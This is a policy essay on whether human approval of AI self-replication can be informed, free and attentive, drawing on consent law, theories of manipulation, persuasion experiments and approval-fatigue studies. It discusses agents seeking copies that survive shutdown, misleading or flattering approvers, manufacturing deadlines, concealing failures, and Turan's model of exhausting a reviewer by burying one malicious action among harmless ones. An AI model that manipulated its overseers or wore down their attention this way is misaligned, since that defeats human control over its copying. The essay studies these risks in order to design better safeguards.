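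People can also approve an action without foreseeing what it will lead to. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too without exceeding its permissions. The same could happen with forty workers that have the engineer's access and a loosely worded job.

Writing the rules beforehand may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did. This counts against the idea that people decide better when no agent is waiting, although one simulated day is a weak test of a policy that a company could spend weeks writing.

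### Approving an unknown risk

Some of the engineer's questions can't be answered at present, however good the prompt is. American rules for medical research deal with this problem by requiring researchers, where relevant, to tell subjects that a procedure may carry currently unforeseeable risks. Nobody knows what a drug will do to a volunteer in its first human trial, but she can still give informed consent because she knows its effects are unknown. By the same reasoning, the engineer could give informed approval if the request clearly listed the questions the developer cannot answer.

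A critic could reply that this makes the condition meaningless. "There may be risks we cannot foresee" is true of every copy of every new model, so it doesn't help the engineer decide which requests to refuse. Accepting it would also favor developers that test less. A developer that had run no tests could meet the standard by attaching the sentence to every request, while a competitor that had spent months testing would have to disclose any alarming results.

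The objection holds against a disclosure that only admits ignorance. A more useful disclosure would say what the developer tested and what happened. "We ran forty copies of this model for 200 hours and none tried to start another" leaves a lot unknown, but it gives the engineer good reason to treat the request differently from one that comes with "nobody has run more than one copy of this model".

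The first human trials of a drug also depend on more than disclosure. Researchers start with a few volunteers and low doses, watch them closely, and stop if something goes wrong. The volunteer doesn't know what will happen, but she knows roughly how much of the drug she will get and who will be watching. An approver is in a similar position if the forty workers run on machines without internet access, cannot start other instances, and stop at six o'clock. She can rule out most of the worst outcomes without knowing what the workers will do, so it seems fair to call her approval informed.

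A copy on a machine outside the developer's control is different, because the approver can't learn from the same request how many copies there will be, where they will run, how long they will last or whether anyone can stop them. If she approves it, she understands only that she doesn't know what she is approving. It is hard to see how that approval would be informed, and a sensible clause would not let her give it on those terms.

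The limits are partly forecasts too. "These machines have no way out" is a prediction that the model won't find one, and Palisade's tests showed how much better models can get at breaking into machines within nine months. An approval that relies on such a limit should therefore lapse when the developer changes the model, because the new model may be able to get past it.

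## Can the approver decide freely when the AI makes the request?

Suppose the engineer does her job properly and asks the agent why it needs forty workers, whether ten would do, and what happens if she refuses. She can look up which machines the workers will run on, but information about the purpose of the copies, the alternatives and the consequences of refusing usually comes from the agent, because the agent planned the job. She therefore relies mainly on information from the system requesting her approval when she decides whether to give it.

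This would matter less if agents described themselves reliably. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can give reasons that didn't drive their actions and can write reports that conceal failures. An agent or an outsider can also falsify an approval message, so a request can appear approved when nobody has approved it. It would help if the company took the facts in a request from a source other than the agent, but the engineer would still hear the agent's case for copying.

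### A doctor with something to gain

Patients have long had to rely on advisers who may profit from the advice. In October 1976, doctors at UCLA Medical Center confirmed that John Moore had a rare leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, told Moore he had reason to fear for his life and recommended removing his spleen. Moore signed a consent form. According to Moore's complaint, Golde arranged before the operation to send parts of the spleen to a research unit without telling him.

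Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle several times to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, which Golde said were necessary for Moore's health. Meanwhile, Golde grew a line of cells from Moore's blood cells. The university patented it, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that wanted exclusive access to it. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde and his colleagues told him they had none.

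In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California took these claims as true for the appeal and held that a doctor who asks for consent must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgment. Even if removing the spleen was the right treatment, Golde had to disclose his interest, because a reasonable patient would want to know what else might lie behind the recommendation. The court noted that such an interest can influence a doctor "consciously or unconsciously".

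That last remark makes the case useful here, because it means nobody has to prove that an agent is scheming. Some interests behind a request to copy are ordinary. A supplier that charges by the instance earns more from forty workers than from one. If the developer trained the agent to finish jobs quickly, the agent may favour extra copies even where they add risk. A sensible engineer would want to know both facts, and whether the model had tried to copy itself in tests.

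The comparison fails for interests that nobody knows about. Golde knew his own plans, but a developer may not know what training has disposed its model to do, and so can't disclose it. The court in *Moore* rejected the part of Moore's claim about his first blood tests because he had not alleged that Golde already planned to exploit his cells when he ordered the tests. A duty to disclose known interests would therefore not cover a hidden disposition to multiply, which is probably the interest an approver most needs to know about.

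*Moore* also put the duty on the doctor who dealt with the patient. The university, a researcher and the companies were not Moore's physicians, so they could be liable only through Golde's conduct. An approval clause would have to put the duty on the people behind the agent instead.

The court conceded to Golde's side that learning of a doctor's interests might distract a patient from his own health, but it left the patient to judge that risk. The equivalent risk for an approver is that she stops noticing the warning "this system may benefit from your approval" because every request carries it. She would learn more from a warning that appears only when tests of the model gave cause for concern.

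### What counts as manipulation

Disclosing an interest doesn't prevent manipulation. Philosophers have found manipulation hard to define, but Faden and Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, place it between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse and isn't convinced he needs the drug, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. An agent has fewer ways to apply this kind of pressure, but it would come close if it told the engineer's manager about every delay the engineer caused.

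In Robert Noggle's theory, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. On this account, an agent could manipulate the engineer without telling her anything false, for instance by keeping her attention on Friday's deadline and away from the workers' ability to multiply.

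Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory as one that depends on what the influencer intends. This makes the theory hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by describing a manipulator as one who influences someone without caring whether the method reveals good reasons to that person. If training rewarded an agent whenever engineers approved its requests, the agent could learn to use whichever phrases got approval, informative or not. It would then fit Klenk's description fairly well, whether or not it intended anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which weak human oversight affects training and is reinforced by it.

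Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends put martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing. Other friends, knowing that she worries about her weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will come across them. These friends have manipulated her, even though they told her nothing false and she stays sober, which by her own account is the better choice.

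The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that nagging and guilt trips are visible, yet most people still call them manipulative. No definition has won general agreement, and some philosophers doubt that one is needed. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that seems wrong and asking whether it is a problem.

This approach is practical for an approval clause, which is meant to stop dangerous copies. It means looking for anything that makes the approver more likely to grant a request she ought to refuse. By this measure, a trick that made her more cautious, like the friends' articles, would still be manipulation but would do the safeguard little harm.

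### Four requests that are hard to classify

Suppose the agent writes, "Forty workers will finish the job on Friday instead of Monday, at no extra cost." This is all true, but it omits that the workers can start more workers. Wording alone can also mislead. In the earlier example, the agent could make the risk sound reassuring by citing the 99% chance of stopping any given copy instead of the equivalent one-in-three chance of missing at least one of the forty.

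Every summary leaves something out and every number needs some wording, but that doesn't excuse an AI for choosing facts to get a yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar argument about *nudges*, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

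If the agent's summary omits a fact that a reasonable approver would want, and the engineer doesn't already know it, then she lacks adequate understanding and her approval is not informed. This is true whether the agent omitted the fact to trick her or by accident, so an inspector may not have to show why the agent left it out, which would be very hard.

Urgency is harder to judge. An agent that says "Approve within five minutes or the job will miss its deadline" is lying if it invented the deadline. A real deadline is a good reason to hurry, but the agent may have created part of the pressure by waiting until the last five minutes to ask for workers it had long known it would need. Someone who regards manipulation as pressure would probably object to this. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it would count as manipulation only if the engineer didn't realise that the agent could have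 asked sooner. Either way, she has five minutes, and if that is too little time to think about forty self-copying agents, her approval fails because she hasn't deliberated enough.

The agent might instead try flattery: "You know this system better than anyone, so you'll see that this is safe." Her expertise is no evidence that the workers are safe, even though the compliment makes it sound like a reason to approve. Most engineers would notice flattery this crude, but the influence of an assistant that has agreed with her pleasantly for months is harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which flattering models endorsed users' conduct more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models over less flattering ones. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude, in some of which users' beliefs, values or actions came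 to fit reality less well, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

None of those people was deciding whether to let an AI copy itself, and someone can like an assistant and still refuse its requests. But the findings suggest that an approver's trust in an agent is poor evidence that the agent has been honest with her.

Finally, the agent might offer a sound argument for copying even though it is disposed to seek copies anyway. Wanting the result isn't enough to make an argument manipulative. Susser and colleagues describe a car dealer who wants her staff to work late in summer and tells them they will earn more commission because shoppers stay out later then. She has a stake in their answer, but they can weigh her reason and decide for themselves. An agent that argued as openly would also be persuading the engineer rather than manipulating them.

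The case would be different if the agent argued for workers to speed up the job when its behaviour was really directed at having copies that would survive a shutdown. Some philosophers hold that manipulators always present a false purpose in place of their real one, and on that view a valid argument can be part of a manipulation. A capable system may also be able to write an equally convincing case for refusing. The engineer could ask for one, and if both cases sound equally good, she shouldn't give much weight to how well they are written.

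### What the law does with a yes obtained unfairly

Even the rule that binds people to contracts they haven't read has exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation. Fraud generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Misrepresentation is broader, and in English law and much of American law, a person who agreed because of a false statement can usually cancel the contract even if the speaker believed it. A true statement can also count as misrepresentation if what it leaves out makes it misleading, but saying nothing usually doesn't.

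These rules suit AI requests quite well because they can be applied without deciding what the agent intended. If the agent told the engineer that workers couldn't start other workers, and they could, her approval would be invalid whether the agent had lied or made a mistake. The widow who signed away her house remained bound because an innocent lender had relied on her signature. The company couldn't claim the same protection, because its own agent misled its engineer.

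The legal remedy for misrepresentation suits AI self-copying less well. A contract obtained by misrepresentation normally stands until the misled person cancels it, and a court can then order people to hand back money or property. But cancelling an approval after forty copies have started doesn't stop any of them. The law's definitions would be more useful as a list of things to check before the copying begins.

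*Undue influence* is the doctrine closest to the engineer's position, because it can apply where nobody has said anything false. In *Allcard v Skinner*, an English case from 1887, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken a vow of poverty and given most of her property to its superior. The rules forbade her to seek advice from outsiders without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal held that the gifts could have been set aside because of the influence the superior's position gave her, although it did not find that the superior had behaved dishonestly. The woman lost because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood before she sued.

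In relationships of trust, such as those between lawyer and client or doctor and patient, English courts presume that the trusting party did not decide freely if the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then prove that the decision was free, often by showing that the trusting party had independent advice.

A similar presumption could apply to approvals. The company would have to show that the engineer had reached her own decision, for example, that she had consulted a colleague who had not been working with the agent. An inspector would not need to find a misleading sentence in a conversation of several thousand words.

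Critics could fairly say that an engineer who relies on an agent is freer than a nun who must obey her superior. The engineer can switch the agent off, and nobody forbids her to ask a colleague. Presuming undue influence whenever someone relies on an agent would also cast doubt on nearly every approval. The English rule avoids a similar problem by exempting ordinary gifts, so it would cover a client who gives her lawyer a house but not one who gives a box of chocolates. For copying, the presumption might apply only to copies that can leave the company's machines or start more copies, and not to a sub-agent that stops in ten minutes.

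### How persuasive AI systems have become

How serious this worry is depends on how well AI systems argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

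The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how much opinions changed compared with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
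|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who already knew more about an issue.

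In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong.

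Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit them. Their experiments don't measure that risk directly, because the participants were giving opinions on public policy in a paid survey and had little to lose by being wrong. An engineer knows her own systems, can check some of the agent's claims and may lose her job over a bad copy. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a company wouldn't normally do with an agent that runs data jobs. Still, knowing that the agent is an AI may not protect the engineer much, since earlier research they cite found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

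A one-line permission prompt also leaves little room for this kind of persuasion, though an approver who clicks yes in two seconds is hardly better off for avoiding it. There is more room once the engineer starts asking questions, as a conscientious approver should. If the agent answers them, she gets more information, but she also gets more claims than she can check, and they come so fast that she has little time to think of objections.

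Limiting the agent to short, slow answers would probably help, but it would not make the agent harmless, because even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as debating champions who had trained for the task. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection, because the engineer only has to stay persuaded long enough to approve the request.

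To measure the effect on approvals of self-copying, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same requests. One group would read a neutral description of each request, and the other would discuss it with an agent that had an incentive to get approval. The difference between the groups' catch rates (the share of dangerous requests they refused) would measure how much harm the conversation did.

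### The Beijing scientists' line on deception

Besides its clause on copying, the IDAIS statement from the scientists' 2024 meeting in Beijing says that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. The scientists' concern about deception has grown since. At the group's meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants pointed to evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers, according to a Chinese news report, 古 (2025), *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*.

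Suppose the agent falsely tells the engineer that its workers can't copy themselves, and she approves them. It isn't clear that this breaks the rule on deception, because a single lie is not consistent deception, and if her company only uses the agent, she is neither its designer nor a regulator.

The wording of the rule on deception is also circular. The lie has to hide the crossing of a red line, and copying crosses the line only if no human has approved it. If her approval counts despite the lie, no line was crossed, so the lie had no crossing to hide. The lie can therefore break the rule only if her approval was invalid, which means the rule can't be used to decide whether it was valid.

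There are still good reasons to read the two rules together. It would be strange to forbid a system from misleading a regulator about its copying but accept approval from someone it had misled about the same thing. Under the statement, developers are also expected to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. A developer relying on human approval could hardly show this if its agent could get that approval by lying.

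Reading the statement's approval and deception rules together fits its purpose better than reading them separately, because it is a short declaration of principle, not a statute drafted by lawyers, and it calls for more work to make its red lines usable. The case against this reading is that the scientists had deception in mind but limited that rule to consistent deception of designers or regulators, and that they asked for "explicit" approval when they could have asked for "informed" approval. Adding a condition to the approval rule would also deprive inspectors of a simple test. A treaty could avoid the argument by saying that an approval obtained by deception is void.

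Such a sentence would cover lies but not flattery or manufactured deadlines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) goes further by calling for red lines on large-scale manipulation. It names decision-makers in high-stakes situations as possible targets and says AI systems might influence them through persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception. The report came out of a workshop whose participants did not all agree on the ideas it lists. A red line of this kind could protect the engineer, but only if someone recognised a request to "scale worker pool to 40" as a high-stakes decision.

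## Does attention survive repeated requests?

Suppose the agent honestly asks to "start 40 copies of this agent, each able to start more". The engineer still has to read the request, and it may be her sixtieth since lunch. She approved the first 59, which were all harmless.

### How approval fatigue sets in

Part of the cause is *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are self-reported and probably too low.

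Each interruption also takes time. Another interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Suppose one request in 1,000 should be refused and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking all 1,000 takes more than eight hours, while clicking through them at two seconds each takes 33 minutes. If a bad approval would lose the company less than a day's work, skipping the checks is arguably sensible. Skipping them isn't sensible when a bad approval could create a copy that nobody can retrieve, but most of the harm from that copy would fall on people other than the engineer.

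Rare problems are hard to spot even for someone who is trying. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on AI permission prompts, describes Norman Mackworth's experiments from 1948 to 1950, in which people watched for an occasional irregular signal and their accuracy fell steeply within the first half hour. It also describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that paused with faults so often that its operators got used to pressing "P" to continue. Some of the faults were real, and six patients received massive overdoses and three died.

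### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with *auto mode*, in which a separate AI program, the classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic defended the change with an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

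Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when they saw the command early in a session and about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

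Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow from its totals.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the company had stopped every command that either the tester refused or the classifier blocked, it would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it let through. Six refusals are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that a tired human is a poor backup for software, because both tend to miss the same commands.

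The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is the clearest sign of fatigue in the study, but it explains little of the overall result. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17%, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and about 870 would still have approved. The testers may have picked up the habit of clicking through requests in other work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

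Fatigue might not explain all of the decline. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the command appeared for each tester. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may be people who click quickly and might have missed the command at the start too.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic ran this study to justify a product change that it had good commercial reasons to make. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, and the company says that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an independent group should repeat the test before anyone builds a rule on it. (*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* calls the experiment "double-blind", which goes beyond Anthropic's own description.)

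The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and any who assumed that the machine held nothing worth protecting were right. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

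The comparison with software leaves out false alarms. A filter that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the August study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives some figures for an earlier version. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, a small sample but more realistic than planted commands. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

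In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would then overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. The classifier treated the approval as covering an act that the approval didn't name, much as a company might treat approval to "scale worker pool to 40" as covering forty agents.

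In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that people who constantly approve actions won't keep a system safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make the approver's attention matter less.

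The 13.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate for people with little at stake. An engineer who could lose her job over a bad copy would probably do better, but to match the classifier she would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did. Nobody has shown that having a stake improves people's attention that much.

### What users do with ordinary prompts

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, according to the August announcement. Anthropic reported 93% in March. Neither rate proves that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

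Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. An approval clause would remove this option, because the law would require a person to approve each copy. An engineer who would otherwise have switched the prompts off would have to click through them, and the log would show a long list of explicit approvals.

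Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users picked their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample covers only flagged sessions from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data.

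Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of its requests for a single permission.

### Warnings, app permissions and drug alerts

Researchers had measured habituation to computer prompts long before AI agents existed. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and further with each repetition.

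A longer follow-up, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), found that people's attention to warnings fell over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people who installed apps on their phones heeded the permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. So habituation isn't permanent and design can reduce it, but a new look doesn't help people understand the request.

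In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the whole list once, before installation. Google later changed Android to ask for each sensitive permission when an app first needs it.

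People who agreed to a list of permissions didn't always want what it allowed. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones for a week and then asked the owners about it. At least 80% of the owners would have blocked at least one permission request, and overall they would have blocked more than a third of the requests.

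Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were no use. When Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, doctors had overridden 52.6% of them, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. Override rates therefore include both sound decisions and inattentive ones, as do approval rates.

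Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating fatigue. They found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. At that rate, clinicians would be about half as likely to accept a third reminder as the first (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). This is a correlation, and visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and busier doctors.

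None of these people were approving an AI agent's requests. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites one closer study, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which covered more than 11,000 reviews of AI agents' work. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Some of that could be because the agents improved or because users learned to give them suitable jobs.

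### Attention as a limited budget

If each request uses up some of a person's attention, asking her about more things can make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simple model. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can handle before her attention starts to slip. She catches every dangerous request up to C. Each request after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance falls to 50% after 50 requests and reaches the 20% floor after 65.

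Turan uses the model to show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and a cautious filter sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer. The reviewer has handled 44 requests when the malicious one arrives. Her chance of catching it is 1 − 0.02 × (44 − 25), or 62%, so the malicious action gets through 38% of the time (40% in Turan's simulation). If a more selective filter sends her only 26% of the harmless actions, she has handled 13 requests, which is within her capacity of 25, and she catches the malicious one. This protection ends once the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions.

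An agent that wanted to copy itself could unintentionally exhaust the engineer who reviews its requests if its way of working produced many small requests before the one to make a copy.

The model also implies a best number of requests to send to a person. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting in Turan's test sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. When the reviewer had to review every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Both rates are high because the test consisted mostly of hard cases, which the filter judged badly.

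All the reviewers in this work are simulated. The 125 actions are realistic examples that Turan labelled himself, but he assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people's behaviour. He acknowledges this and calls for a human study. Two of his assumptions look wrong, one too optimistic and the other too pessimistic. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. It also never recovers, whereas Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found that people partly recover between working days.

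The size of the model's decline is at least plausible. Anthropic's testers lost about 70% of their initial catch rate after 50 or more prompts, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 in the model loses that much after 60.

### Why a broad definition of a copy weakens each approval

The company in the earlier example started 5,000 sub-agents a day. Suppose its agents also ask five times a day to run a copy on a machine outside the company's control. If the law counts only these outside copies, one reviewer gets five requests a day. That is well within her capacity, and in Turan's model she catches every dangerous one.

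If every new instance counts as a copy, there are 5,005 requests. The company would need 21 full-time reviewers, and each would still get about 238 requests. Their attention would fall to its minimum around the 65th request, and over the whole day they would catch about 35% of the dangerous ones. A request to send a copy to an outside machine, the kind the bans' supporters fear most, would go from certain refusal to about a one-in-three chance of refusal.

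The broad definition has some merit, because a narrow one leaves the 5,000 internal copies without human review. If one outside request and one internal request are dangerous on a given day, reviewers catch one of the two under the narrow rule and an average of 0.7 under the broad rule. If there are four dangerous internal requests instead of one, reviewers still catch only one under the narrow rule, but they catch an average of 1.75 of the five under the broad rule. A broad definition can therefore stop more bad copies in total while letting the worst kind, outside copies, through more often. Which definition is better depends on how much worse an outside copy is and on how many of the internal requests, if any, are dangerous.

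These numbers depend on an invented fatigue curve, but Anthropic's measured rates follow the same trend. If approvers tired as Anthropic's testers did, they would be about three times as likely to refuse a dangerous request when they had few other requests to answer than when they had many.

Sceptics of case-by-case approval suggest leaving the internal copies to a policy or a program. This would soften the trade-off, because the approver's attention wears down with the number of requests that reach her. The definition of a copy matters because it determines that number when a clause requires a human to approve every copy.

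### Could copying requests be kept rare?

A supporter of human approval could accept all this and reply that engineers needn't see copying requests often. Some agent systems already work this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, automatically approves actions inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and asks the user only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. A similar system for copying would ask the engineer only when a copy could leave the developer's machines or start more copies.

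There is good evidence that people can take a rare warning seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked past 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings, which often appeared on harmless sites. Users probably heeded malware warnings partly because they were rare, usually indicated a real threat, and filled the whole window.

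However, people don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that they did in the experiment that compared standing rules with case-by-case approval. Seven of the 18 actions in the experiment's simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. None of the participants had a professional software background.

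| How the group handled permissions | Prompts per person | Share of overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Software let some actions through and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Wrote standing rules, and answered prompts where a rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The groups that saw fewer prompts approved more of the overreach. Comparing the last group with the others isn't entirely fair, because its members saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. The people most opposed to an action could have blocked it in advance, but even counting those automatic refusals, 60% of the overreach in that group went ahead.

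Yan's details also weaken the apparent conclusion that people write bad rules. Participants' firm rules ("allow" or "never") blocked 31 of 46 overreach actions, or 67%. When the rule was "ask", participants refused only a third of such actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they mostly put off the decision until a prompt arrived and then said yes. People who picked "never" may have been more cautious to begin with, but the pattern gives some support to deciding about copies in advance, provided the policy allows or forbids them outright.

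Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Among other differences between the studies, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took only a few minutes, and more than a third of the requests deserved refusal. That last difference may matter most. People seem to look harder when they keep finding requests to refuse, and they will rarely find any in a company where nearly every copying request is legitimate.

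A rare request can also get too little attention if it looks like frequent ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that habituation to frequent, unimportant notifications can carry over to a security warning that resembles them. An engineer might see only one copying request a week and still click through it in two seconds, because it appears in the same box as the hundred file edits she approved that morning. To prevent this, the request would have to look different or go to someone who doesn't answer the agent's other prompts.

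The plan-rejection figure is the most encouraging evidence for this reply. Users usually see a plan once, before the work starts, when they are thinking about the job as a whole. A developer could put the copying decision there: "This job will use up to 40 copies of the agent. They cannot start others, and they stop at six o'clock." One decision would replace dozens of interruptions, and the user could change the number before the agent made any copies.

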